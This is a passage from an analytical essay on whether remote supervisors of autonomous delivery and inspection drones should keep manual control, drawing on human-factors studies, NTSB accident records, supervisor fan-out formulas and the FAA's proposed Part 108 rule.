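In some recent experiments, the machine already drives or flies itself, and researchers study how the operator intervenes. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a simulated ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone flying ahead of it as a forward-looking sensor. In one condition, the vehicle sometimes asked the operator whether to take over. In the other, it continued without input. The drone's information agreed with the vehicle's own sensors half the time and conflicted with them the other half.

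People felt significantly more responsible when the vehicle asked for their decisions, without a corresponding increase in mental workload. Conflicting information made them more likely to take manual control but did not significantly increase their decision time. The decision-time result concerns disagreement between sensors, so it is not evidence that one level of automation leads to faster decisions than another.

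Frequent drivers and people with a strong sense of direction took longer to decide when the sources conflicted, and were more confident in their own judgement. People who played video games reported lower workload and tended to decide faster. Experiments with mainly students or gamers as participants may therefore make a control mode look easier than it is for other operators.

Andersson and Othman favour asking the operator and displaying how old the drone's view is. Their results support this as a way to keep people engaged. But they varied the ground vehicle's automation rather than the drone's, and participants answered with a keyboard and did not have to drive out of trouble, so the results do not show whether taking over made the journey safer.

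*AITL-WING-HITL* (Kuru, Worthington and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the University of Central Lancashire in England, that lets one person intervene in the flight of several autonomous drones. The operator uses a force-sensitive hand controller that commands movement along three axes and rotation around them. The system also keeps a live digital copy of the surrounding air traffic to help prevent collisions. Kuru and colleagues tested the controller with participants and concluded that people and onboard software can work together to perform tasks well.

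The research question was whether such cooperation is effective and efficient, not whether taking over by hand is safer than sending a command. The team includes staff from two companies partnering in the project, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Adding delay to the comparison

The Duke, NASA and FAA experiments did not vary delay, although delay is the main reason to expect supervision to be safer. A small driving experiment by Zhang and colleagues varied both delay and control method, and found that onboard assistance helped at delays of 400 milliseconds or more but not at 200.

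NASA's times can be used to estimate where a similar crossover might lie for a large drone. Suppose the simulated link had negligible delay and changing heading takes four corrective moves by hand but one command with the autopilot. By Sheridan and Ferrell's rule, each second of delay would then add about four seconds to the manual time and one second to the autopilot time.

| Link delay | Autopilot | Manual |
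|---|---|---|
| None | 31 s | 27 s |
| 0.5 s | 31.5 s | 29 s |
| 2 s | 33 s | 35 s |

By a rough estimate, stick control and heading commands would be equally fast at a delay of about 1.3 seconds. A pilot would respond sooner with a stick over a cellular link, and sooner with a heading command over a slow satellite link. Waypoint mode would not be as fast as manual control until the delay reached nine seconds.

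These figures measure only the time to comply, not errors such as overshooting or losing height, which a hand-flown aircraft might make along the way. An experiment testing the safety claim would need to count such errors under at least three kinds of control, each over a fast link and a slow one: sticks in Stabilized mode, sticks in Position mode, and a short menu of commands. Comparing the menu with Position mode would show whether the menu adds any safety beyond what the onboard control loops provide.

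## How supervision fails and how many drones one person can watch

In most of those experiments, each person looked after one aircraft for a short session, and Williams's participants knew that theirs might fail. A supervisor at a delivery company may watch several drones for a whole shift in which nothing goes wrong, and people are bad at several of the things this job requires.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used examples from process plants and flight decks to explain why supervision fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

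### Watching when nothing happens

Experiments published by 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can reliably watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

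In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Cummings and her colleagues ran a four-hour simulation in which a largely automatic team of vehicles needed the operator's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants spent almost half of their time distracted. The researchers filmed them and noted when they turned away from the screen, according to MIT News. The highest scorer was also the most attentive, but the next best scored almost as well while distracted 30 per cent of the time. An MIT thesis, *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control*, also found that a light workload left operators distracted most of the time but did not necessarily hurt their performance.

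Distraction does little harm when problems can wait. Suppose a supervisor is distracted 30 per cent of the time, in spells that average one minute and are exponentially distributed, like the link dropouts in the earlier example. If a problem allows 10 seconds for a response, the chance that the supervisor is distracted when it starts and stays distracted for the full 10 seconds is 0.3 × e^(−10/60), or about 25 per cent. If it allows five minutes, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. A good average score in a slow simulation is therefore weak evidence of how the same person would cope with a crane's jib six seconds away.

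An attentive supervisor may still trust the automation too much. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. Operators also cannot check most of the system's decisions in real time, because a computer decides faster and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. If a company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a weak check on it, which is why Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task".

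Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

### Taking over from the automation

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to understand it. Endsley studied people after an expert system, a program that makes decisions using stored rules, had taken over their navigation task. When the system failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. This was most likely because they had gone from working with the information to passively receiving it. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control they had kept.

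Bainbridge described a similar problem in process plants. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from automation has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Figures from automated driving give a rough idea of how long a takeover lasts. Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car completely. A drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 225 metres in 15 seconds and 600 metres in 40. A drone supervisor who only has to press "hold" should be quicker, because the autopilot steadies the aircraft. But the supervisor still has to understand the situation well enough to choose the right command. At Nogales, the pilot chose the wrong one because he mistook a stopped engine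 for a lost link.

If taking over means flying by hand, the operator may also be out of practice. Bainbridge observed that people who stop using a physical skill lose its finer parts first, such as how strongly to correct and when. After months of monitoring, an operator may overcorrect and make the machine swing back and forth, much as a pilot does over a slow link. The operator then has to work out whether the swing comes from the original fault or from their own corrections. People usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would for routine flying.

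Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it mainly by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would not have the same understanding. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in each shift, or giving them practice in a simulator. Operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

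Endsley's later review, *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), calls this an "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more capable and reliable, its operators become less aware of what it is doing and less able to take over. Better automation may still prevent more accidents than it causes, but a company cannot assume that its supervisors will catch the remaining failures.

Some failures should not require a person to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to any failure that developed within seconds. She argued that engineers should not build a process if they could not provide that response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. She gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that cannot simply be switched off. A quadcopter is a partial exception because it can often hover or land where it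 is, although landing is a poor option above a busy road.

### A valid command that was wrong

Even two trained, attentive people can approve the wrong command. On 13 November 2020, a US Customs and Border Protection MQ-9 was on a training flight at Sierra Vista, Arizona, in daylight and good visibility, according to RecallCheck's *General Atomics MQ-9*, which reproduces NTSB data. The plan was to take off, fly once around the airfield and land automatically.

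Aviation Accidents App's *Aviation Accident Summary WPR21LA054* reproduces the NTSB's findings. Construction work had displaced the runway's threshold, so aircraft had to touch down further along than usual. During the checks before landing, the trainee selected a landing profile that did not allow for this, and the instructor also missed the mistake. Shortly before touchdown, the pilot began a go-around, but the landing gear hit a trench in the runway. The aircraft then hit the ground, caught fire and was destroyed. The NTSB listed the selection of the wrong profile as the probable cause and the failure of both people to notice it as a contributing factor.

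The wrong profile was a bounded command in the sense that it came from a limited set and the aircraft could fly it. It would have passed a check on speed, altitude or battery charge. The aircraft could have rejected it only if someone had entered the starting point of the usable runway when construction began. That person could simply have removed the old profile from the menu until the work was finished.

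A Global Hawk crashed after a similar mistake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. The aircraft had begun a missed-approach route when a second pilot and an instructor took command. They sent an altitude override instead of a new route. Neither realised that the aircraft was still on the missed-approach route, 4,000 feet higher than the route required. It could not descend fast enough, overshot the base and crashed.

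This error would have been easier for a computer to catch than the one at Sierra Vista. Checking the whole predicted path would have shown that the aircraft could not lose the extra height in the distance left. The check would have needed no new information about the runway.

Both crews included an instructor, which shows the limits of adding a second person. Two people who each miss one error in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent. But a menu option that looks right to one person will often look right to the other, so their combined miss rate could be much closer to one in ten.

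### Could a supervisor have stopped these drones?

Delivery drones fly themselves for almost the whole trip, so their accidents give some idea of what a remote supervisor can do. On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The times below come from NTSB records reproduced by an independent site, NTSB Reports (2025).

| Time | Event |
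|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a work site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone sets off |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop, about 150 feet from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone sets off |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from a height of about 200 feet |

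Amazon's crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up soon after the first scan and could have stood there for about four hours before the next one. A supervisor who relied on the scan would have had no reason to stop the first drone. To prevent that collision, somebody would have had to report the crane, or the drone would have had to detect and avoid it.

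The second collision was much easier to prevent. The second drone departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, and it flew for 99 seconds before it began to drop. The second drone's record on NTSB Reports does not describe what Amazon's supervisors saw or did in that time. But even a supervisor who knew nothing about the crane could have kept the second drone on the ground because the first had disappeared on the same route. Software could also block launches along a route whenever a drone on it stops reporting.

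Amazon's internal review found no system faults, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. More frequent inspections would help prevent the first kind of collision, though a crane can still go up between inspections. The automatic block would have prevented the second collision without anyone finding the crane.

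A supervisor would have had almost no chance of preventing two earlier crashes. During tests in Oregon in December 2024, two MK30s mistook rain for the ground and stopped their propellers more than 200 feet up. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) says that a software update had made their lidar, which measures distance with laser light, more prone to misreading rain. An object dropped from 200 feet reaches the ground in about 3.5 seconds. In that time, a supervisor would have had to recognise an unusual failure and send a command, and the drone would have had to restart its propellers and stop falling. A second onboard source of height data would have been far more useful than a supervisor, as with the Fire Scout that shut down at 500 feet.

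In the most recent case, a bystander saw the danger first. On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered a bottle of shampoo to a garden in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. Kimmins (2026) reports in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong* that the customer, Jim Brennan, noticed the drone was underneath a wire and realised it would hit the wire when it climbed. The drone struck the wire, a fibre-optic cable, and lost a propeller. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*, it came down on a neighbour's garage or shed and became tangled in power lines. Nobody was hurt.

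Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reports that federal regulators are investigating. They have not yet explained what Amazon's remote staff could see. To notice the cable in time, a supervisor would have needed a view of the space above the drone and would have had to be watching that view during the few seconds before the climb. Brennan had that view but apparently no way to stop the drone. A "hold" button in the customer's app might have prevented this accident, although it would also let a customer keep a drone hovering until its battery ran low. The drone might also have missed the cable if it had climbed back along the path it took down.

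### Estimating how many aircraft one person can handle

If supervisors have seconds or minutes to act, the number of other drones that need their attention matters. Researchers call the number of machines one person can manage the fan-out. The simplest estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a drone can fly acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it when it does need attention.

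Suppose the neglect time is 120 seconds and the interaction time is 20. After dealing with one drone, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs attention again, which is long enough to deal with six others. The operator can therefore manage seven in all:

number of aircraft = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7

The formula also shows why bounded commands let one person manage more drones. A drone in Stabilized mode near a wall might have a neglect time of less than a second, so its pilot can fly only that drone. A drone that can hold its position or follow a route has a much longer neglect time.

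An operator with seven drones in this example would never have a free moment. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Each drone takes 20 seconds out of every 140, so that limit would allow only four.

The formula also assumes that drones need attention one at a time. If each of seven drones independently needed attention one-seventh of the time, two or more would need it at once about 26 per cent of the time. With four such drones, this would happen about 10 per cent of the time.

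Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time to the estimate. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They also counted the time an operator spends making a decision, but treated it as part of the interaction time. The revised formula is

number of aircraft = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Adding 20 seconds of waiting to each interaction cuts the number of drones one person can supervise in the example from seven to four. The next table also includes a more capable drone that can fly for ten minutes without attention.

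| Waiting time per interaction | Aircraft with a neglect time of 120 s | Aircraft with a neglect time of 600 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 31 |
| 20 s | 4 | 16 |
| 40 s | 3 | 11 |
| 100 s | 2 | 6 |

Drones that can operate unattended for five times as long may therefore not increase the number one operator can supervise. If their reliability makes the operator so inattentive that each problem waits 100 seconds for a response, the limit falls to six drones, fewer than the original seven.

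Cummings and Mitchell measured real waiting times by asking 12 people, most with military or flying experience, to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed plans when targets or threats changed. Each operator had one of four kinds of help: a text table, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or a timeline with automation that armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

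Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in queues and 82 seconds while operators worked on a problem. Some operators flew a drone into a threat area without trying to redirect it, or forgot to attack a target and left the drone circling.

Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help. The smallest cut was with the veto system, which left operators to handle only the exceptions. In the earlier example, these cuts would reduce seven drones to between two and four.

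The recommendations included warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but operators unexpectedly became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they missed problems that had already arisen. Following a suggestion could also create a new conflict elsewhere.

Only three people used each kind of help, and the simulated missions ran several times faster than real ones, so the percentages may not apply to a delivery service. Cummings and Mitchell also present the formula as an upper limit on how many aircraft one person can manage, not a prediction. The finding that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues is probably more useful than any particular number of aircraft.

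### From four aircraft to a hundred

Studies of real operators give very different limits on how many drones one person can supervise, mainly because "supervising" can mean different tasks. In the first experiment by Porat and colleagues, five experienced military operators each checked the health of five simulated drones against a paper list. Checking one drone took about five minutes, so a fault could go unseen for 25 minutes until the operator returned to that drone. With moderate automation, an experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 drones, but only three when also managing each drone's mission and camera.

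According to Aerospace America, operators who looked at still pictures of a ten-aircraft display told researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center that watching so many would significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended their talk, said they had firmly described supervising more than four aircraft as problematic.

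Four is not a measured limit, because the warning came from simulations and from operators' comments on the mock-ups. The researchers did fly five drones at once, but each supervisor watched only one. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told Aerospace America that the right number depends on what the operator has to do, and that the results may not apply to every kind of drone.

*Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), an FAA-funded study by the university consortium ASSURE, modelled one person supervising much larger fleets, of up to 100 delivery drones. It simulated 8,875 shifts without emergencies, varying the number of drones, the length of shifts and how quickly new drones took off. Most of these changes had little or no effect on the supervisor's estimated workload.

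That result offers limited reassurance because the researchers had to assume how workload grows with fleet size. Their modelling software would have added the same amount of work for each drone, which they considered unrealistic, so they chose a logarithmic curve based on how long people take to search a display. On such a curve, going from 50 drones to 100 adds only as much work as going from 25 to 50. The model also covered only the cruise phase of each flight and measured workload, not accidents.

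The simulation included some emergencies, such as a lost link or a mid-air collision. In the best case, the supervisor immediately passed the affected drone to a second supervisor who dealt only with unexpected events, and the workload hardly rose. It rose more when the first supervisor had to handle the problem alone. The researchers also simulated mind-wandering by having the supervisor scan the display 10 or 50 per cent more slowly for a short time. This had little effect, but the researchers chose the size of the slowdown themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how dangerous mind-wandering would be.

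ASSURE had also planned to test people, but it dropped those trials in 2021, partly because no suitable control system was available and partly to expand the modelling. Its review of about 100 earlier papers found no field studies resembling the operations companies have in mind, and very few that measured safety through collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations.

The flights in ASSURE's model lasted at most 20 minutes. A supervisor who divided 20 minutes equally among 100 drones would have 12 seconds for each flight, including the time to work out what the drone was doing. At that ratio, most flights would have no meaningful human supervision unless something drew the supervisor's attention to them.

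*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes larger simulated teams, in which software coordinates 200 aircraft and a human keeps the authority to override it. If that person spent 20 seconds considering each aircraft, reviewing all 200 once would take more than an hour.

Regulators have set no single limit on how many delivery drones one person may supervise in the US. ASSURE notes that the ordinary US rules for small commercial drones prohibit one person from operating more than one at a time. Delivery companies fly under separate approvals and exemptions, so the limit depends on what the FAA has approved for each company.

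### Where the spare attention goes

Bounded commands free much of the operator's attention. A company can use that attention to watch each drone more carefully or to give each operator more drones. Giving each operator more drones saves money, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that delivery companies are expanding ahead of the Part 108 rule.

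Whether supervision is safer than hand-flying could depend on how many drones each person supervises. In an invented example, hand-flown drones have 30 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while supervised drones need a person's help 100 times in the same number of hours and crash if they do not get it. A supervisor with one drone helps in time on 90 of those occasions, leaving 10 accidents, a third as many as hand-flying. A supervisor with ten drones helps in time on only 60, leaving 40 accidents, a third more than hand-flying. A trial with one supervisor per drone therefore cannot show that a service with ten drones per supervisor will be safe.

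Adding drones can also help, up to a point. In this example, each drone needs help once every 1,000 hours. A supervisor who works 1,000 hours a year would deal with one real problem a year when watching a single drone, and ten when watching ten. The busier supervisor would get more practice and probably be less bored. Some companies might therefore find that a few drones per person is safer than one.

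Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Pennsylvania State University, thinks people should not have to sit and wait for automation to fail. She wants it to behave like good subordinates, who can work alone but also "know their limits and when to call for help", Brinkmann reported in Aerospace America. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, unnoticed problems accounted for 63 to 72 per cent of all waiting time, so drones that always alerted the operator when they needed help could remove most of the delay.

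A drone can call for help only if it detects that something is wrong. The MK30s in Oregon misidentified rain as the ground, so they detected no problem to report. Making drones more sensitive would catch more problems but also produce more false alarms. If each of ten drones raised a false alarm once every ten hours, the supervisor would get one an hour, or about 100 for every real problem. Many people would start dismissing them without looking. The supervisor also has to answer genuine calls correctly. Waymo's assistant gave the wrong answer when the car in Austin sent a query about the school bus.

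Another way to keep people engaged is to require their approval before the automation acts. Porat and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators of several simulated vehicles performed better this way than under manual control or when the automation acted unless they vetoed it. But requiring approval increases interaction time, so each person can manage fewer drones.

A company should also set its number of supervisors by its worst hour instead of its average one. Suppose one person supervises 20 delivery drones, and each needs a 20-second decision every 20 minutes. The supervisor is busy only a third of the time. But if a thunderstorm arrives and every drone needs a decision within two minutes, the supervisor can handle only six of them in time.

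If the company planned for the storm by assigning six drones to each person, its supervisors would be busy for only 10 per cent of an ordinary hour, and boredom would become the main risk. It could instead keep reserve supervisors for emergencies, like the second supervisor in ASSURE's model. They would help when one drone in a large fleet has a problem, although they would start with little knowledge of the flight. A storm affecting every drone at once could overwhelm them too, so each drone would still need a safe preset response it can carry out before anyone has time to check the drone.

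## Whether operators should keep manual control

A person supervising 20 delivery drones cannot fly one by hand without neglecting the other 19. A roof inspector with a single drone doesn't have this problem and may want manual control to look behind a chimney. Under the FAA's proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), both operators would have the same kind of controls, which would not include manual control.

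### What the FAA proposed

The FAA (2025) published the proposal in the Federal Register on 7 August 2025 (90 FR 38212). It would add a Part 108 to the US aviation regulations for routine BVLOS flights such as deliveries, crop spraying and surveys. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones would fly at or below 400 feet, and some could weigh up to 1,320 pounds.

The FAA would require each drone to have "simplified user interaction". DroneXL quotes the FAA's explanation that this requirement "would not permit pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control". It would exclude rudder pedals, sticks, yokes, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. Operators could use push buttons, knobs or a touchscreen, but only for simple commands such as changing airspeed, altitude or heading. In Williams's ranking of control levels, operators would keep the top two levels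 and lose the two below.

Many companies now fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) under waivers from Part 107, the ordinary rules for small commercial drones, which allow hand-flying. The proposal would end those waivers, leaving most commercial operators with no legal way to hand-fly a drone they cannot see. Police and fire services that fly under separate government authorisations would apparently keep those authorisations.

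A company, instead of a pilot, would be responsible for the safety of each flight. It would appoint an operations supervisor to run the programme and flight coordinators to watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on that make and model in the previous 12 months, plus whatever training the company provided. DroneXL points out that a drone would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's approved instructions called for one, so some drones could fly with nobody watching.

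The manufacturer's instructions would also set how many drones one coordinator may oversee. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises the proposal as requiring that a coordinator have no more drones than they can manage safely, both in normal conditions and in an emergency. A company that planned for emergencies as well would give the supervisor in the thunderstorm example six drones instead of 20.

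The FAA reasons that a drone has nobody on board to take charge, and that the industry has come to rely on technology more than on human intervention. Since the systems would do most of what a pilot does, the FAA proposes to approve the systems and hold the company responsible for them and for its staff. Small drones under Part 107, by contrast, "rely heavily on user input and hand flying", so the FAA tests their pilots.

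This is a fair description of drone delivery and a good reason not to test coordinators on manual flying skills they will never use, but it is not evidence that manual control causes crashes. The ban on manual control and the light training requirements do depend on each other, however. A coordinator with five hours' experience would seldom save a failing drone by flying it manually and might easily crash a working one. If the FAA allowed manual control again, it would also have to require people who could use it.

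### The case for keeping the sticks

According to *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the public comments, the main objection was that the proposal would remove "the safety backstop of human intervention" and ground existing operations that rely on skilled pilots.

Commercial UAV News quotes Greg Reverdiau, a co-founder of the training company Pilot Institute, telling an industry audience that the coordinator would never physically tell the aircraft what to do. That goes a little too far, because coordinators could still intervene by using buttons to send commands such as "climb" or "turn to 270", which do tell the aircraft what to do. The dispute is about whether those commands are enough when something goes wrong.

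Current practice gives the opponents a good argument. Aloft, which sells airspace software to drone operators, told the FAA that most BVLOS flights today combine automation with human control, and that pilot intervention is a deliberate safety measure "proven under thousands of waivers". DJI's *Part 108 Can Unlock BVLOS. Let's Make Sure It Works For Everyone* adds that security patrols, inspections and first-responder flights often switch between automatic and manual control, and that the drones already have onboard limits. The proposal would exclude DJI's automated docking stations because their design keeps a pilot in the loop. Both companies have a commercial interest. Waivers are also only permissions to fly, so we can't tell from their number how many flights followed, how often pilots took over, or how those takeovers ended.

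Inspectors want to change their plans during a flight. In a joint comment, the American Gas Association (2025) and seven other energy and chemical associations ask for "some amount of manual control during an approved flight". They say that without it, an inspector who spotted a possible leak could not circle back with a joystick for a closer look and would need a new flight plan.

In that example, the flight plan and the command interface are separate restrictions. A joystick would not make the detour legal if the approved flight plan forbids it. If the plan allows the detour, a command such as "go back 20 metres and hold" or "circle this valve" would be enough. A joystick is more useful when the inspector cannot describe the movement in advance, such as when looking under a pipe from several angles. Pressing a button thirty times to move the drone half a metre at a time would get the same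 view, and the drone would hover safely after each move, but the work would be slow.

Emergency work is harder to reduce to a fixed set of commands. The Drone Response Lab at the University of Notre Dame, which has flown swarms of small drones under a waiver, argues that many valuable public-safety flights depend on a pilot working with the automation and making critical adjustments in real time. It asks the FAA to recognise a spectrum of autonomy. The lab's two-page comment does not specify which adjustments require direct manual control, so it is better support for flexible control in general than for manual flying.

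The most specific objection is Pilot Institute's warning, reported by DroneXL (2025), that the required interface would prevent manual control if GPS failed. A coordinator could still command a heading and an altitude, which need only a compass and a pressure sensor. But the drone would drift with the wind, and stopping it over a safe spot requires knowing its speed over the ground. A person can judge that speed from the video when the drone cannot measure it. The pilot who flew a drone to open space in the FleetScape simulation did so after GPS failed.

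Pilot Institute also complained that the proposed collision-avoidance requirements do not cover ground hazards such as cranes, and cited the two Amazon drones that crashed at Tolleson. Manual control could have helped only if someone had seen the crane in time, and that person could have pressed "hold" instead.

### A separate path for piloted flights

A coalition of Pilot Institute and five other groups wants the FAA to keep most of Part 108 for autonomous flights and add a path for low-risk flights with a pilot, according to DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108*.

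| | FAA's proposal | Coalition's extra path |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Buttons, knobs or touchscreen | Ordinary controller, or a simple pre-programmed route |
| Who is responsible | The company | The remote pilot |
| FAA certificate | None | Part 107 certificate with a new BVLOS rating |
| Experience on the model | 5 hours in the last 12 months | 10 hours |
| Drones per person | Set by the manufacturer's instructions | One, unless the FAA grants a waiver |
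| Approval of the drone | New airworthiness acceptance | None |

The path would cover three kinds of flight. The first is flight just beyond the pilot's sight. A drone could go half a mile without an observer, two miles with either an observer or ground equipment that detects other aircraft, and further within that equipment's validated range. The second is farm flights, which could go up to 50 feet above the ground and as far as the drone's control link reached. The third is "shielded" flights, which would stay within 200 feet of a structure, a line of trees or terrain, where crewed aircraft seldom go. The coalition says Canada already allows something like the first kind, and that New Zealand allows shielded flights within 100 metres of a structure.

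These limits mostly address collisions with crewed aircraft, which is reasonable because those could kill people. They do less to reduce the risks of flying by hand. A shielded flight keeps the drone away from helicopters by keeping it close to a wall, where a pilot with delayed video has the least room for error. The distance limits should keep many links short, but the plan sets no maximum delay. A drone half a mile away on a congested cellular network could lag more than one five miles away on a good radio.

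The rating has a similar gap. Candidates would take a written test of 40 to 60 questions, have flight training, and renew the rating every two years with a free online course. But the coalition wants the ten hours of experience to be within sight of the drone, so someone could meet that requirement without ever having recovered a drone using video alone. A practical test with the video delayed by 300 milliseconds would be a much better measure of whether the pilot could act as a backstop.

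### Testing the backstop argument

A manual override prevents some crashes and causes others. It reduces the total if

f × s > t × c

Here f is the chance, on each flight, that the automation fails and the drone will crash unless someone flies it by hand, and s is the chance that the person prevents the crash. The variable t is the chance that the operator takes over when the automation would have finished the flight safely, and c is the chance that this takeover causes a crash. Failed rescues do not count as harm, because those drones would have crashed anyway.

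Nobody has published good values for all four, so these are only illustrative. If f is 0.0001, s is 0.3, t is 0.001 and c is 0.05, then f × s is 0.00003 and t × c is 0.00005. In 100,000 flights, the override would prevent three crashes and cause five.

The result is easy to reverse by changing any one of four values. The override would do more good than harm if operators saved more than half of the failing drones, crashed fewer than 3 per cent of the healthy ones, or made fewer than 60 unnecessary takeovers in 100,000 flights. It would also do so if the automation failed more than once in 6,000 flights.

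In practice, several of these values change together. The next table gives numbers per 100,000 flights, and all of its inputs are invented.

| Situation | Failures | Saved | Unneeded takeovers | Takeovers that end in a crash | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 3 | 5 |
| Practised pilot, one drone, fast link | 10 | 60% | 100 | 1% | 6 | 1 |
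| Unpractised supervisor, ten drones, slow link | 10 | 5% | 100 | 15% | 0.5 | 15 |
| Less reliable automation | 100 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 30 | 5 |
| Failures that leave three seconds to act | 10 | 0% | 100 | 5% | 0 | 5 |

To save a drone after a failure, the operator must get control in time and then fly it to safety. The starting value of 30 per cent for the chance of a save could mean that the operator gets control in time in 60 per cent of failures and succeeds in half of those. A practised pilot who was already watching the drone might manage 80 and 75 per cent, or 60 per cent overall. A supervisor with nine other drones, a two-second delay and no recent practice might manage 20 and 25 per cent, or 5 per cent overall. These conditions also make an unnecessary takeover more dangerous, which further weakens the case for the override.

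So far, the comparison has been between manual override and no intervention. Part 108 would still let the coordinator send commands such as "hold" or "land", which could save some of the drones that a pilot could save by flying them manually. If those commands would have saved two of the three drones in the first row, adding manual control would prevent only one more crash and still cause five. The failures that favour manual control are those in which the drone can still fly but the commands no longer work properly, such as a loss of position. Opponents would have a stronger case if they could say how often such failures happen.

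The argument for an override also weakens as automation improves. If failures fell to 1 in 100,000 flights and nothing else changed, the override would prevent 0.3 crashes and still cause five. The operator's chance of preventing a crash when the automation fails would probably fall as well, because of Endsley's automation conundrum.

The calculation does not clearly favour the FAA, however, because the proposed testing would leave the failure rate very uncertain. According to DroneXL, a new drone design would have to complete 150 hours of test flights without a failure that made it unsafe. A design that had one such failure every 50 hours, or every 300 ten-minute flights, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a pilot could save 30 per cent of the failing drones, an override would prevent about 100 crashes in 100,000 flights and cause five.

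To show with the same confidence that failures occur no more than once in 10,000 flights, the manufacturer would need about 5,000 hours of testing without a failure. Because the proposal has other safeguards, including backup power and propulsion, a drone that passes would probably fail much less often than once in 300 flights. But 150 hours of testing cannot show that manual control is unnecessary as a backstop.

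Some of the missing numbers would be easy to collect. About 100 manual takeovers without a crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk per takeover is below 3 per cent, and companies with waivers may already have that many in their logs. Estimating how often pilots save failing drones is harder, because real failures are rare. Researchers could cause failures in a simulator without telling the pilots when to expect them. Under the proposed rule, companies would report losses of control and unplanned landings to the FAA, so the failure rate should become clearer after a few years of flights.

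The number of crashes doesn't measure how severe they are. A takeover that scrapes a small drone against a wall does much less harm than a 1,320-pound drone coming down on a busy road. If pilots mostly prevented severe crashes while causing minor ones, an override could increase the number of crashes and still reduce the number of people hurt.

### Designs in between

The FAA could allow manual control only while the delay on the drone's link stays below about 200 milliseconds, a delay at which participants in the driving study by Zhang and colleagues still coped well. The drone would measure the delay and, if it rose above the limit during manual flight, stop and hover. This rule would remove the worst case in the table, but it would also prevent an operator from manually steering a drone that had lost both its GPS and its fast link to jamming and was drifting towards a tower.

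Onboard limits on the stick inputs can also make takeovers safer. If the limits cut the chance of a crash from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and the other starting values stayed the same, an override would prevent three crashes and cause one.

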